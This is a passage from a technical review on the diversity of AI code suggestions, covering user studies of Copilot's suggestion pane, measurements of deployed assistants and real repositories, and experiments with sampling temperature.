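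Larger models produced slightly more distinct valid programs than smaller ones from the same family (d = 0.26). In a separate analysis, Shypula and colleagues added models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families to cover more sizes, and divided each model's score by its number of parameters. Small models, down to about 500 million parameters, were the most efficient by this measure. The calculation strongly favors small models, because a model with 70 billion parameters would need nearly nine times the score of one with 8 billion to match it, and no score can exceed 1. The result is relevant to someone who generates programs in bulk on a fixed budget, but is little help in choosing the model that gives the best set of ten.

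### An error in the printed formula

Dividing the number of distinct behaviours by the number of programs drawn gives a fair comparison only between sets of the same size. As a set grows, new programs increasingly repeat earlier behaviours, so the ratio falls even if the model has not changed. Shypula and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the share of all pairs of programs that differ. The formula as printed scores a pair 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and behave the same way, and 1 otherwise.

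Under that rule, a valid program and a broken one count as different. Ten identical valid programs score 0. Five identical valid programs and five broken ones score 0.56, because 25 of the 45 pairs combine a valid program with a broken one. The measure would then give a higher score to a model that breaks half of its output, contrary to its purpose.

The main results for code do not depend on this formula. According to an appendix, most of the experiments count distinct behaviours instead, which gives both sets in the example the same score, 0.1. The experiments use the pairwise measure only on valid programs, so no pair can contain a broken one. In another appendix, a pair scores 0 if either program is invalid, which correctly gives the second set a score of 0. The version in the main text is therefore most likely a mistake, and anyone who implements it would overstate the variety of unreliable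 models' output.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Karouzos and colleagues describe post-training as a collapse of variety, while Shypula and colleagues describe it as a gain. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure variety. Karouzos and colleagues use the average distance between two outputs, which does not depend on how many programs work. Shypula and colleagues use effective semantic diversity, which divides by the number of programs drawn, so each additional valid program can raise the score by adding a new behaviour. When they compare only pairs of working programs, both groups find that the later models produce more similar programs, in structure on MBPP and in behaviour on the open-ended tasks.

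Differences between the tasks explain most of the remaining gap. When an exercise has only one right behaviour, all correct programs behave alike, so effective semantic diversity cannot exceed one behaviour per problem. Extra correct programs add variety only if they use different methods, and on MBPP they mostly did not. The Vendi score of the correct programs fell from 1.9 in the base model to 1.4 in the final Think model and 1.3 in the final Instruct model, even though those two models wrote more correct programs and the score can rise as a set grows. Developers should expect more usable variety from post-trained models when they ask for project ideas or synthetic training examples, which resemble the open-ended tasks, than when they ask for a specific function, which resembles MBPP.

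Neither study can separate the effect of a training method from the effect of its data. The Think and Instruct lines differ in their teachers, topics and answer formats as well as their starting points. In both studies, the order was mostly fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, so a later stage may appear harmless only because an earlier one had already removed the variety it would have removed. RL-Zero avoids that problem, but most of its models barely improved at writing programs. The Allen Institute for AI developed both the Olmo 3 and Tülu models, so the two studies are less independent than they appear.

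The Olmo 3 results may also depend on temperature. Karouzos and colleagues retested the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1 and top-p 0.7. On MBPP, its variety over all outputs rose from 0.29 to 0.43, so testing every model at temperature 0.6 understated the base model's lead on that task. They did not test the post-trained models at higher temperatures. If post-training mainly makes token probabilities more lopsided, a higher temperature might restore some of the lost variety, and the same setting would not suit models equally well before and after training.

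## Laboratory studies of programmers choosing among suggestions

Measurements of model output show how often suggestions repeat, but not how the repetition affects the programmer choosing among them. A few research groups have watched programmers make that choice. Their studies had only 12 to 28 participants, many of them students, and used models that are now several generations old. None of the studies described here experimentally varied the diversity of the suggestions, so they show how people handle similar suggestions but not whether the same people would have done better with more varied ones.

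### Copilot's suggestion pane

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot when it still ran on Codex. Fifteen worked in academia and five in industry, and 11 had never used Copilot. Each spent 20 to 40 minutes on one of four tasks while talking through their work. The tasks were a chat server, a chat client, a program to generate and plot number sequences, and a string puzzle.

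When participants already knew what to write, they wanted short completions and rarely opened the pane of up to ten suggestions. But 14 of the 20 used it on tasks where they were unsure how to proceed. Some picked one suggestion and edited it. Others took only parts, and one who had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java copied just that line. Another read the first suggestion closely, found that it did not call the function they wanted, and looked for a similar one that did. Near-identical suggestions suit that kind of search, because the programmer wants a small variation on a program they have already read.

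The same participant only skimmed the later suggestions, and another assumed the first was the closest to what they had asked for. Barke and colleagues call this anchoring. Five participants found the pane tiring or had trouble seeing meaningful differences between the suggestions, and one of them asked for a feature to highlight the parts that differed. The researchers also analysed videos of five programmers who streamed their work online. One of these programmers expected the pane to offer diverse suggestions and was sometimes disappointed.

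Two participants treated repetition as a sign that Copilot was confident. One was using Python's socket library for the first time, saw that the suggestions all called the same method, and accepted the first one offered at the cursor. The participant felt sure of it because "it seems Copilot has seen this pattern enough".

### Suggestions that looked alike but behaved differently

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave 17 participants, 15 of them students, five fixed suggestions for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of its suggestions was correct. The other was to compute statistics from a table using pandas, a data-analysis library, and two of its suggestions were correct. The researchers collected the suggestions with slightly different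 prompts, so the sets may have been more varied than repeated samples from one prompt.

Five participants said that having several suggestions gave them ideas or points of comparison. Four, including one of those five, found the suggestions hard to tell apart, and one of the four described them as "all almost the same thing".

Three participants accepted a wrong suggestion for the letter-pair task because they didn't notice that it handled ties incorrectly. One of them ran no code. The other two ran only one suggestion, so they never saw that the other suggestions returned different results for the same input. One of these two had trusted an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically. Comments may influence programmers' choices more when programs otherwise look the same. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) found in a JavaScript experiment that programmers, whatever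 their expertise, adopted more AI-written code when it included comments.

Eight of the 17 participants had an editor that showed each variable's value beside the code as soon as they previewed a suggestion. The other nine had to run the code and add print statements. All six failures to judge the suggestions occurred among those nine. In three cases the participant accepted a wrong suggestion, and in the other three the participant ran out of time before deciding on the pandas suggestions. One participant who ran out of time had run all five suggestions but lost track of which had looked promising.

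The difference was not statistically significant for either task. If three of 17 people fail by chance, all three will be in the group of nine 12% of the time. Across both tasks, five of nine people failed at least once, compared with none of eight (p = 0.03 by the same test). However, that count mixes two kinds of failure, and Ferdowsi and colleagues did not make this comparison. On the pandas task, participants with live values also spent a smaller share of their time reading the suggestions (14% against 30%) and reported less mental effort. Neither difference was significant on the letter-pair task.

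### What repetition is evidence of

Agreement among the suggestions gave the participant who trusted the socket call real information. Samples from one model all come from the same distribution, so the share that contain a pattern estimates the probability the model assigns to it. That probability tracks correctness only where the model is well calibrated, meaning that programs it assigns a probability of 90% are correct about 90% of the time.

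Repetition across suggestions is fairly good evidence that a call to a common library is correct. The model has probably seen the call in a lot of public code, and a call that many programmers use is likely to exist and work. Repetition is much weaker evidence for a detail that depends on the particular request, such as how to resolve a tie.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns a person's age and gets ten suggestions. Nine divide the number of days since birth by 365, with different variable names. The tenth checks whether this year's birthday has passed.

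```python
# Nine of the suggestions
def age(born, today):
    return (today - born).days // 365

# The tenth
def age(born, today):
    had_birthday = (today.month, today.day) >= (born.month, born.day)
    return today.year - born.year - (not had_birthday)
```

The first version ignores leap days. For someone born on 10 March 2000, it returns 20 on 5 March 2020, when the correct age is 19. The error appears only in the five days before that birthday, so a developer who tested one random date from the preceding year would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The tenth suggestion is a better warning of the error, but a developer who takes repetition as a sign of confidence will discard it.

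If ten people had written the ten programs separately, a developer could place considerable trust in the majority. Suppose that each person has a 60% chance of writing the correct version and otherwise makes the mistake in the other version. A developer with no initial preference should then give odds of $(0.6/0.4)^{9-1}$, or about 26 to 1, that the nine are right. The calculation does not apply to ten samples from one model, because a misconception learned in training affects all of them. If the model's most common answer to a request of this kind is correct 60% of the time, regardless of how often the model gives it, nine matching samples still have a 60% chance of being correct.

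How much the suggestions repeat also depends on the temperature, which the developer may not see. If one token decides between the two versions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of the wrong one from 60% to 88%, so the developer sees the mistake in about nine of ten suggestions instead of six.

Removing duplicates can distort the count in the other direction. Barke and colleagues describe the suggestions in Copilot's pane as unique. If eight of ten samples are identical and the other two share a second method but differ in variable names, a pane without duplicates shows the first method once and the second twice. Software that chooses by majority vote has a related problem. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that bug fixes that include tests often lose such votes. Test code varies more than the fix itself,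 so these patches split into many small groups.

In an example from *Grounded Copilot*, an invented programmer named Emily trusts three suggestions because they are similar, but the one she uses contains a mistake that the paper does not point out. She wants a histogram of the first digits of the Fibonacci numbers, sees that all three suggestions call `plt.hist`, and copies part of the first. That suggestion sets the bars with `bins=range(0, 10)`, while another uses `bins=10, range=(0, 10)`. The two look equivalent, but the first creates only nine bars and counts the 8s and 9s together. Together they are about as common as 4s, so the last bar would be about as tall as the bar for 4 when it should be the shortest. The repetition was good evidence that `plt.hist` was the right function, but not that its settings were right. Emily also runs the code and looks at the chart, so she has a chance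 to notice the mistake.

Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, describe an "illusion of independent confirmation" in web search. Glassman looked up how often older mothers have twins, and two automatic answers gave the same percentages. Both came from one web page, and the figures applied only to assisted reproduction. In another search, two answers about folic acid differed by a factor of ten, so she opened both sources and found that they addressed different groups of women. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that varied suggestions can be useful because a visible disagreement gives the reader a reason to check.

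Experiments outside programming suggest that people respond to an AI system's displayed confidence but may not notice when it is inaccurate. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that participants relied more on an AI system's prediction when they could see that its confidence was above 80%. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), participants who had met confidently wrong answers later bet less on the system, an average of 5 cents instead of 7. But the first experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found no significant difference in trust between systems with accurate and inaccurate confidence scores.

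### Two costs of a uniform set, and a benefit

One problem with near-identical suggestions is that they waste the developer's time. A developer who has read one of the nine faulty age functions learns nothing from the other eight, but has to look at them to find that out. If the ten suggestions appear in random order, someone who stops after three has only a 30% chance of seeing the one that differs.

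Near-identical suggestions give a developer less to compare. If all ten suggestions use the same correct method, checking one is enough, whereas each new method in a varied set needs its own check. This helps only if the developer quickly recognises that the suggestions are the same, which several participants in these studies found difficult.

The other drawback is that programmers can miss an alternative that the set does not contain, however carefully they read. They could still think of it themselves, but two studies suggest that they are less likely to do so when shown suggestions.

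Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell (2024), in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, asked 12 computer science undergraduates to define Java interfaces, naming the types and methods. Each student worked with Copilot on, with Copilot off, and with suggestions they could see but had to type out by hand. Four students named each concept under each condition. The researchers measured variety as entropy in bits, which is 0 when all four choose the same name and 2 when all four differ. For an interface that reads and writes data, all eight students who saw suggestions chose `DataSource`, while the four without them chose four different names.

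Across all concepts, entropy was 1.04 bits lower with Copilot on than with it off, and 0.90 bits lower when the suggestions were only visible. A drop of one bit halves the effective number of names. Having to type the suggestion made no significant difference, so convenience does not explain most of the effect. Three students said they could have improved on Copilot's names but it was not worth the effort.

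More predictable names are not always worse. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot on chose `Movable`. Without Copilot, the names ranged from the uninformative `Move` to the precise `TakesSingleStep`. Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell suggest that Copilot removes some of the worst names and some of the best, though this rests on one researcher's informal reading. The study looked at names, the most superficial kind of variety, rather than algorithms.

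Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, studied whole programs. Twenty students each worked on two tasks with Copilot's chat, running GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. Raters judged 32 of the 40 assisted solutions and 18 of the 40 unassisted ones fully correct. For algorithmic tasks, the assisted solutions had significantly more similar embeddings than the unassisted ones, even after the researchers excluded incorrect solutions, but both sets contained about the same number of distinct ideas.

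Part of that similarity may come from how finished the programs were. Only 19 of the unassisted solutions ran, compared with 35 of the assisted ones, and some were pseudocode or plain English. An embedding may separate a sketch from a working program even when both use the same method. Saghi and colleagues also report more diverse solutions from people who devised their own approach and used Copilot to implement or check it than from those who relied on it for the approach. Participants were not randomly assigned to these ways of working, so the first group may simply have been more inventive.

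To weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, a study would need to give programmers sets of suggestions with the same number of correct programs but different numbers of algorithms, then compare the programmers' accuracy, time and final choices.

### Interfaces that make differences visible

A tool can spare the programmer some of the comparison by running the suggestions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built TiCoder, which has a model write tests as well as programs and runs every test on every program. Before showing any code, it asks the user whether a particular test should pass, then removes the programs that behave differently. To choose the test $t$, it counts the programs that pass, $|G_t^+|$, and the programs that fail, $|G_t^-|$, and prefers the test with the highest score:

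$$s(t) = \frac{\min(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}{\max(|G_t^+|, |G_t^-|)}.$$

A test that divides the programs equally scores 1, and either answer then removes half of them.

In the user study of TiCoder, 15 programmers judged five suggestions for each of three tasks, four buggy ones from GPT-3.5 and one correct one. Average correctness was 0.40 when they saw all five without tests. It was 0.84 when they first decided whether two tests should pass, and 0.64 when they supplied the expected outputs themselves. Only the increase to 0.84 was statistically significant. Both versions of TiCoder lowered reported mental effort from 45 to below 30 on a 100-point scale, without significantly changing the time taken.

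Supplying outputs was harder because people made mistakes on edge cases. One task asked for the smallest integer, counting from 0, that is missing from a sorted list. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0, but half of the participants who had to supply it entered 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder removes the correct program, so the user never sees it.

Participants who answered correctly had three or four suggestions left to read. The smaller set may have helped, but only a little, since it raised the chance of guessing the right program from 20% among five to 25% among four or 33% among three. The tests probably helped more, because they gave participants concrete cases to reason about.

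TiCoder works best when the suggestions behave differently, and Fakhoury and colleagues chose sets of five programs in which each test would catch one or two. In the age example, a test that exposes the leap-day mistake separates one program from the other nine and scores only 1/9. If all ten programs shared the mistake, the test would score 0 and rank below any test that divided them, even though it is the test the developer most needs to see.

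The same problem arises with bug-fixing tools, whose lists are longer. In *Show Me Why It's Correct*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested iFix on sets of 7 to 33 patches that all passed the project's tests. iFix groups patches with similar text, shows one from each of at most five groups, and displays a table of runtime values with the differences in colour. Each of 28 programmers fixed one bug with iFix, one with an earlier tool that filters patches by asking questions, and one by inspecting the full list. All 28 found a correct patch with iFix, compared with 26 using the earlier tool and 20 using the list. They took 7.5 minutes on average with iFix, 11.1 with the earlier tool and 11.8 with the list.

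Grouping by text, like other text measures, cannot distinguish a trivial change from a decisive one. In one of the bugs, the program stored the product of two sample sizes as an `int`, and a later calculation exceeded the largest value an `int` can hold. The correct patch changes one word, from `int` to `double`. Another patch makes the same change and also drops `final`, which doesn't affect the result, while others alter the formula and pass the tests by accident.

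Only three participants used the button that rejects a patch and all similar ones. Wang and colleagues suspect the others feared losing the correct patch. Participants used the runtime tables far more than the grouping features, so the study is better evidence for showing programmers what programs do than for showing them a varied selection.

Recent systems let software make more of the choice between patches written by coding agents. *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026) describes a system in which one agent compares two candidate patches against the project's history. The system skips this review if the candidates are identical, which saves computation but means that a mistake shared by both gets less scrutiny than a difference between them.

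*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the correct fix is usually among an agent's candidates but is easy to pass over. Its method, PatchFusion, combines individual edits that recur across the candidates, sometimes producing a fix that no single candidate contained. It repaired more bugs than choosing by consensus or asking a language model to choose. Repetition is thus useful evidence about parts of a patch even when no whole patch is right, although a recurring error could also enter the combined patch. The comparison used benchmark bugs and automatic selection, so it does not show whether programmers would choose better if the recurring edits were marked.

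## Observations of deployed assistants and real codebases

Researchers can estimate how many suggestions are worth reading by testing everything a deployed tool returns, without recruiting programmers. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2025) did this with GitHub Copilot and 2,025 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They obtained 17,048 Python solutions, about 8.4 per problem, although Copilot's panel offers up to ten.

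Copilot's first solution was less likely to be correct than the others, and later solutions were no less likely to be correct than earlier ones. Oertel and colleagues therefore advise developers who will check only one solution to skip the first. Checking four or five was generally enough for common problems. Copilot rarely solved new or difficult problems. Checking every solution was the only way to be sure of not missing a correct one, but it was usually not worth the effort.

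The figure of four or five could arise without any repetition. If each suggestion had an independent 55% chance of being correct, five would include a correct one 98% of the time, so the other five would barely improve the odds even if all ten used different algorithms. The rule helps a developer who wants one working program rather than several working methods to compare.

### Position in the panel and hidden duplicates

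Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2024), in *GitHub Copilot*, ran a similar test on 1,760 LeetCode problems in four languages, with more than 50,000 submissions. They say Copilot's suggestions are ranked from most to least likely to be correct. The table combines their counts for easy, medium and hard problems. The percentage for each position covers only the problems for which Copilot returned a suggestion in that position.

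| Language | First correct | Second correct | Fifth correct | Tenth correct | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 59.9% | 58.3% | 54.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% |
| C++ | 58.0% | 57.0% | 55.7% | 48.0% | 74.5% |
| Python | 55.5% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 43.6% | 69.0% |
| Rust | 45.1% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 37.1% | 66.9% |

Comparing the first and second suggestions is fairest, because nearly every problem had both. The first did slightly better in three languages and slightly worse in Rust. In Python, which Oertel and colleagues used, it beat the second by almost four points, so the advice to skip the first suggestion may not hold for every version of Copilot. Still, both studies suggest that position is a poor guide to correctness.

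The low figures for the tenth suggestion are harder to interpret. In Java, Copilot returned a tenth suggestion for 47% of the easy problems and 72% of the medium ones, so the tenth suggestions come from a harder mix of problems. Even among problems of equal difficulty, Copilot may return all ten suggestions more often when the model's confidence is low and its samples differ.

Copilot's panel also hides some duplicate suggestions. In an example that Siroš and colleagues reproduce, the header shows ten solutions out of ten with "Duplicates hidden". The task is to decide whether a string of bits ends in a one-bit character, where 0 is a one-bit character and 1 starts a two-bit character. In their results, they list eight C++ submissions for this task, all correct. If the header and the results come from the same request, Copilot hid two duplicates.

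The filter left at least one near-identical pair. The first two suggestions move through the bits from left to right, advancing one place after a 0 and two after a 1, and then check where they stopped. One calculates the step by adding 1 to the bit, and the other uses an `if` statement.

A short set of remaining suggestions can mean that the model repeated itself, but Copilot also returned short sets for other reasons. In Python it averaged five or six suggestions per problem, and for 469 problems it returned none after five requests. In Rust the average fell from 8.8 on easy problems to 5.6 on hard ones, although hiding duplicates should shorten the sets most where the model is surest of its answer. The average of 8.4 in the study by Oertel and colleagues is ambiguous for the same reason.

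Similar suggestions can still differ in whether they work. Checking the whole panel instead of only the first suggestion raised the share of problems solved by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the language. Some of these gains may come from suggestions that use the same algorithm with small corrections, a difference that can't be detected by counting algorithms.

Sobania, Petke and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis*, collected 100 Copilot suggestions per problem through repeated requests. They compared these with programs from genetic programming, which repeatedly alters a population of programs and selects those that do better on the tests. On a subset of eight problems, Copilot's programs varied less in measures such as length and complexity. But Copilot succeeded significantly more often on over half of the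 benchmark problems. Genetic programming also produced larger and more complex programs, so some of the extra variety may be unnecessary code.

### One suggestion at a time

According to Microsoft's *Github Copilot*, a design example with an image from March 2022, the tool offered several solutions so that the user's choice would clarify what they wanted. If ten suggestions all use the same algorithm, the choice shows only which names or layout the user prefers.

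Copilot's main displays now show one proposal at a time. For VS Code, GitHub lists ghost text, which is dimmed code at the cursor, and next edit suggestions, which predict the location and content of the developer's next change. GitHub's description does not mention the panel of ten suggestions, although the Microsoft training material cited earlier does.

An assistant that shows one suggestion at a time can repeat itself in later suggestions. In an early analysis of suggestions that overlapped with existing code, GitHub (2021) removed cases in which Copilot made a suggestion, the developer typed a comment line, and Copilot offered something very similar again. A more specific comment can help, but the developer has to know which alternative to request. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions gives "use recursion" as an example of a comment that influences the type of algorithm.

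GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company trained a custom model for this feature. GitHub first trained the model further on deduplicated code from nearly ten million repositories. Removing duplicates may help variety slightly, because repeated copies would give some solutions extra weight. GitHub then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to fill gaps between existing pieces of code. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward valid code in the project's style, relevance to the surrounding code, and suggestions that saved the developer effort.

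GitHub tests candidate models by running the code they generate, having another language model score it, and asking its own developers to try the models. It then gives different models to different users and compares measures such as the acceptance rate (the share of displayed suggestions that users accept) and the number of accepted characters that remain in the code. A new model raised the acceptance rate by 12% and the number of retained characters by 20%.

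GitHub reports that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and that focusing heavily on this measure could favour many short, simple suggestions. It therefore added other targets, including the number of suggested characters that users keep. An early version of the reinforcement learning favoured longer completions so strongly that the model added too many comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary ones.

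GitHub does not list the variety of a suggestion set among its targets. It does not say that its training reduces variety, but the acceptance rate gives a reason to expect it. Suppose that in some context 70% of developers would accept only program A and the other 30% only program B. A tool that always shows A has an acceptance rate of 70%. One that shows A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time has a rate of $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%. Always showing A also leads to more retained characters if the programs are equally long and developers keep what they accept.

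Always showing A is therefore sensible for a single inline suggestion but not for a panel, just as the behaviour that scores best on pass@1 can differ from the behaviour that scores best on pass@10. If developers read the whole panel, one that contains both programs satisfies everyone, while ten copies of A satisfy only 70%. The effect on a real panel depends on how strongly GitHub optimises these measures and whether the same model fills the panel, but GitHub's description doesn't specify either.

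### Similarity inside long-lived projects

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that assistants make finished software more alike by comparing versions of 25 Java and 25 Python projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. All the projects had begun before 2021 and showed traces of coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files and run tests with little supervision.

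For 2021 they used all the functions in a project apart from trivial ones, and for later years only the functions added since the previous version. They used an embedding to find up to 20 close matches for each function, then scored each pair in three ways. Two scores came from CodeBERT and CodeT5, embedding models further trained to recognise functions that do similar things. The third, CodeBLEU*, combines overlap in wording with overlap in syntax trees. They took the median score for each project so that large projects would not dominate.

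In Java, similarity fell significantly by two of the three measures. Compared with 2021, the CodeT5 score was 0.055 lower in 2024 and 0.052 lower in 2026, and the CodeBLEU* score was 0.044 and 0.040 lower in those years, respectively. CodeBERT showed no significant change, and none of the measures changed significantly in Python.

The Java result is weaker evidence of growing variety than it appears, because the 2021 functions came from much larger pools. Projects averaged about 20,000 functions in 2021 but only about 2,000 new ones in 2024. The 20 closest matches are the top 0.1% of a pool of 20,000 but the top 1% of a pool of 2,000, so matches from the smaller pool will usually be less similar even if developers write as before. Marchezan and colleagues acknowledge this bias. Drawing random pools of equal size from each version would reduce it.

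The comparison between 2024 and 2026 avoids most of the problem because the pools were similar in size. Java similarity hardly changed. In Python, CodeBLEU* rose in enough projects to produce a large effect size, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). These figures give no evidence that similarity kept falling, and it may have risen in Python.

A high similarity score can also reflect ordinary copying. In one project's 2026 version, a function in the main code and another in the tests look up a workspace's identifier through the same web address. Their similarity is 0.8 by both embedding and CodeBLEU*. Moving the shared code into one function would lower the project's similarity without introducing a new algorithm.

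Other evidence suggests greater similarity. Marchezan and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied a large collection of scientific code and found changes in naming, complexity and similarity that matched the characteristics of model-written code.

### Duplication in code labelled as AI-written

Comparing code by year mixes AI-assisted and unassisted code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, tried to separate the two by searching public code for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". They worked out which function or file each comment referred to, then matched that code with up to two pieces of similar size and in the same language, written before the project's first known AI-assisted change and taken from the same project. They found matches for 36,855 functions and other small units,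 and for 7,471 files.

A tool that detects copied text marked 14.3% of the lines in the AI-written code as duplicates, compared with 27.6% in the human code. Nearly all of the difference came from text repeated between files. The AI-written code had slightly more copied passages per file (0.50 against 0.45), which Mao and colleagues interpret as a different pattern of duplication.

The human sample was about twice as large, which gave its files more chances to match one another. Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison with each piece of AI-written code paired with one piece of human code, and still found more duplication between the human files. Their pairing method may also have raised the duplication between human files, because it searched nearby folders first, where files often share code.

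A codebase can contain less copied text without using a wider range of algorithms. A developer who once copied a function from another file may now ask a model to write one, and the new function could use the same algorithm with different names. Comparing the algorithms in functions that serve the same purpose would show whether a project had gained any new ones.

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used a detector to find code that a language model had probably written, then compared it with GPTCloneBench, a benchmark collection of code clones. None of this code matched in the Zap and Pandas repositories, and at most 3.09% matched in Guava, Jadx and Kafka. This is weak evidence against repetition across projects, because the detector can misidentify authorship and the benchmark may not cover the tasks in those repositories.

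### Why uniform suggestions need not make projects alike

The studies of Copilot's panel compare answers to one request, but requests differ between real projects. GitHub describes sending the model the code around the cursor along with material such as snippets from open tabs. A model can therefore repeat itself in its answers to each request and still write different code for different projects.

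Entropy makes the distinction precise. If $Y$ is the program that a model writes and $C$ is the context it receives, then

$$H(Y) = H(Y \mid C) + I(Y; C).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid C)$ measures the average variety among programs written for the same context, such as those in one suggestion set. The mutual information $I(Y;C)$ measures how much the program depends on the context. Their sum, $H(Y)$, is the variety across all contexts.

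Suppose eight equally common projects each handle errors differently, and a model always follows the local convention. Every suggestion set then repeats one program ten times, so $H(Y \mid C) = 0$. But the model writes eight different programs across the projects, so $H(Y)$ is 3 bits. A model that ignored the context and chose equally among three programs would give each developer a more varied set, but it would write only three programs across all the projects, and $H(Y)$ would be about 1.6 bits.

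Following a project's conventions can make its functions more alike while keeping the project different from others. GitHub rewards its model for following project style, and Marchezan and colleagues note that written instructions for coding agents may reinforce existing patterns. They compare functions within each project, so their measurements cannot show whether projects are becoming more like one another. New projects may be the most likely to resemble one another, because they give the model little existing code to follow.

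Marchezan and colleagues also suggest that newer models may be less repetitive, mainly in Java, than those Chon and colleagues tested. Their project data cannot establish this, because a project's functions could become less alike if developers took on more varied tasks, even if the model still gave the same answer whenever a request was repeated.

Finished code also differs from a model's output because people choose what to keep. Siroš and colleagues cite a GitHub figure that users accepted about 26% of Copilot's suggestions. Mao and colleagues describe the code they studied as selected, edited and integrated by developers, and suggest that this may explain why it resembled human code more closely than AI-generated code did in laboratory studies. They also found that AI-assisted changes received more follow-up edits over the next 30 and 90 days than the human changes used for comparison.

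### Who wrote the code, and what they would have written otherwise

A project's history rarely records whether a person or a model wrote each function. The 2021 versions that Marchezan and colleagues call "pre-LLM" may include code written with Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview that June. The 2026 versions contain code by both people and agents. If a model wrote a third of the new functions, and the average similarity of that third rose by 0.09 as a result, the average for all new functions would rise by only 0.03, less than the changes measured in Java.

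Comments that credit an AI tool identify its code more directly, but they favor developers who disclose its use. Someone who accepts a one-line completion is unlikely to add such a comment. Mao and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged the AI label correct for 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. Those checks provide little evidence about assisted code that nobody labelled.

Even perfect records of authorship would not show what developers would have written without assistance. They might have copied an online answer, reused code from the same project or devised a new method. All 50 projects in the study by Marchezan and colleagues had adopted agents, so the study could not compare them with similar projects that had not. Changes in staff, requirements or libraries could have produced the trends it observed.

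GitHub randomly tests different models on users, so it could run an experiment that addresses part of this problem. It could give some developers a model whose suggestions are more varied but equally correct, then compare the algorithms that remain in each group's code months later. Including a group without suggestions would also show how much assistance changes what people write.

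## Experiments with sampling settings, prompts and mixtures of models

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still change its temperature, the prompt, or the mix of models that generates the suggestions. Temperature is the easiest to change, but the best value depends on how many samples the developer will use. For the Codex model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred. *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) reports a similar pattern. With one sample, Codex solved 38.8% of HumanEval at temperature 0.2 and 22.4% at the default of 1. The best temperature was 0.6 for ten samples and between 0.6 and 0.8 for a hundred.

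Suppose, for example, that at temperature 1 a model begins with a common approach 98% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time, and that each of the next 100 tokens has a 0.1% chance of breaking the program. An easy problem needs the common approach, and a hard problem needs the rare one.

| Temperature | Easy problem, one sample | Hard problem, one sample | Hard problem, a hundred samples |
|---|---|---|---|
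| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1 | 89% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 2.7% | 94% |

A low temperature is best for a single sample because it gives the model the best chance of solving the easy problem. With a hundred samples, the model solves the easy problem at any of these temperatures, so the best temperature is the higher one, which makes the model more likely to solve the hard problem.

The temperature at which added errors outweigh the benefit of added variety differs between models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that a temperature of 0.8 already lowered pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) found the same trade-off in LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model. This newer kind of model fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing strictly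 from left to right. As the temperature rose through the first five of seven settings, pass@5 on HumanEval rose from 45.7% to 59.6%, while pass@1 fell from 45.7% to 40.2%. At the highest setting, pass@5 fell to 13.7% and pass@1 to 4.3%.

Some recent models lose less correctness at high temperatures. In Jangra and Muresan's experiment, Gemma 4 31B's correctness barely fell as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.2.

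### Raising the temperature at selected tokens

Most of the damage from a high temperature happens at tokens where the model has no useful choice. In the earlier example of a model with three strategies, a set of ten contained 1.7 distinct working strategies at temperature 1 and 0.4 at temperature 2. If the software used a temperature of 2 for the token that determines the strategy and 1 everywhere else, the set would contain 2.5.

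That token is hard to find. To look for it, Zhu, Li and colleagues had CodeGen, an open code model with two billion parameters, predict human-written reference solutions (*Hot or Cold?*, AAAI conference, 2024). They ranked the tokens of each solution by how poorly the model predicted them. The first token of a line ranked on average around the 70th percentile, and the first token of a code block, such as the body of a loop, ranked around the 80th. At these points the programmer chooses what kind of statement comes next, and syntax then restricts the rest of the line.

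Their method, adaptive temperature (AdapT) sampling, checks before drawing each token whether that token will begin a code block. If so, the software divides the logits by a higher temperature $a$. Otherwise it divides them by a lower temperature $b$. The method needs no further training or extra model calls, but the developer must control the sampling code.

The table compares AdapT with the best of four fixed temperatures, from 0.2 to 0.8. The figures are pass@15.

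| Model | HumanEval, fixed | HumanEval, AdapT | MBPP, fixed | MBPP, AdapT |
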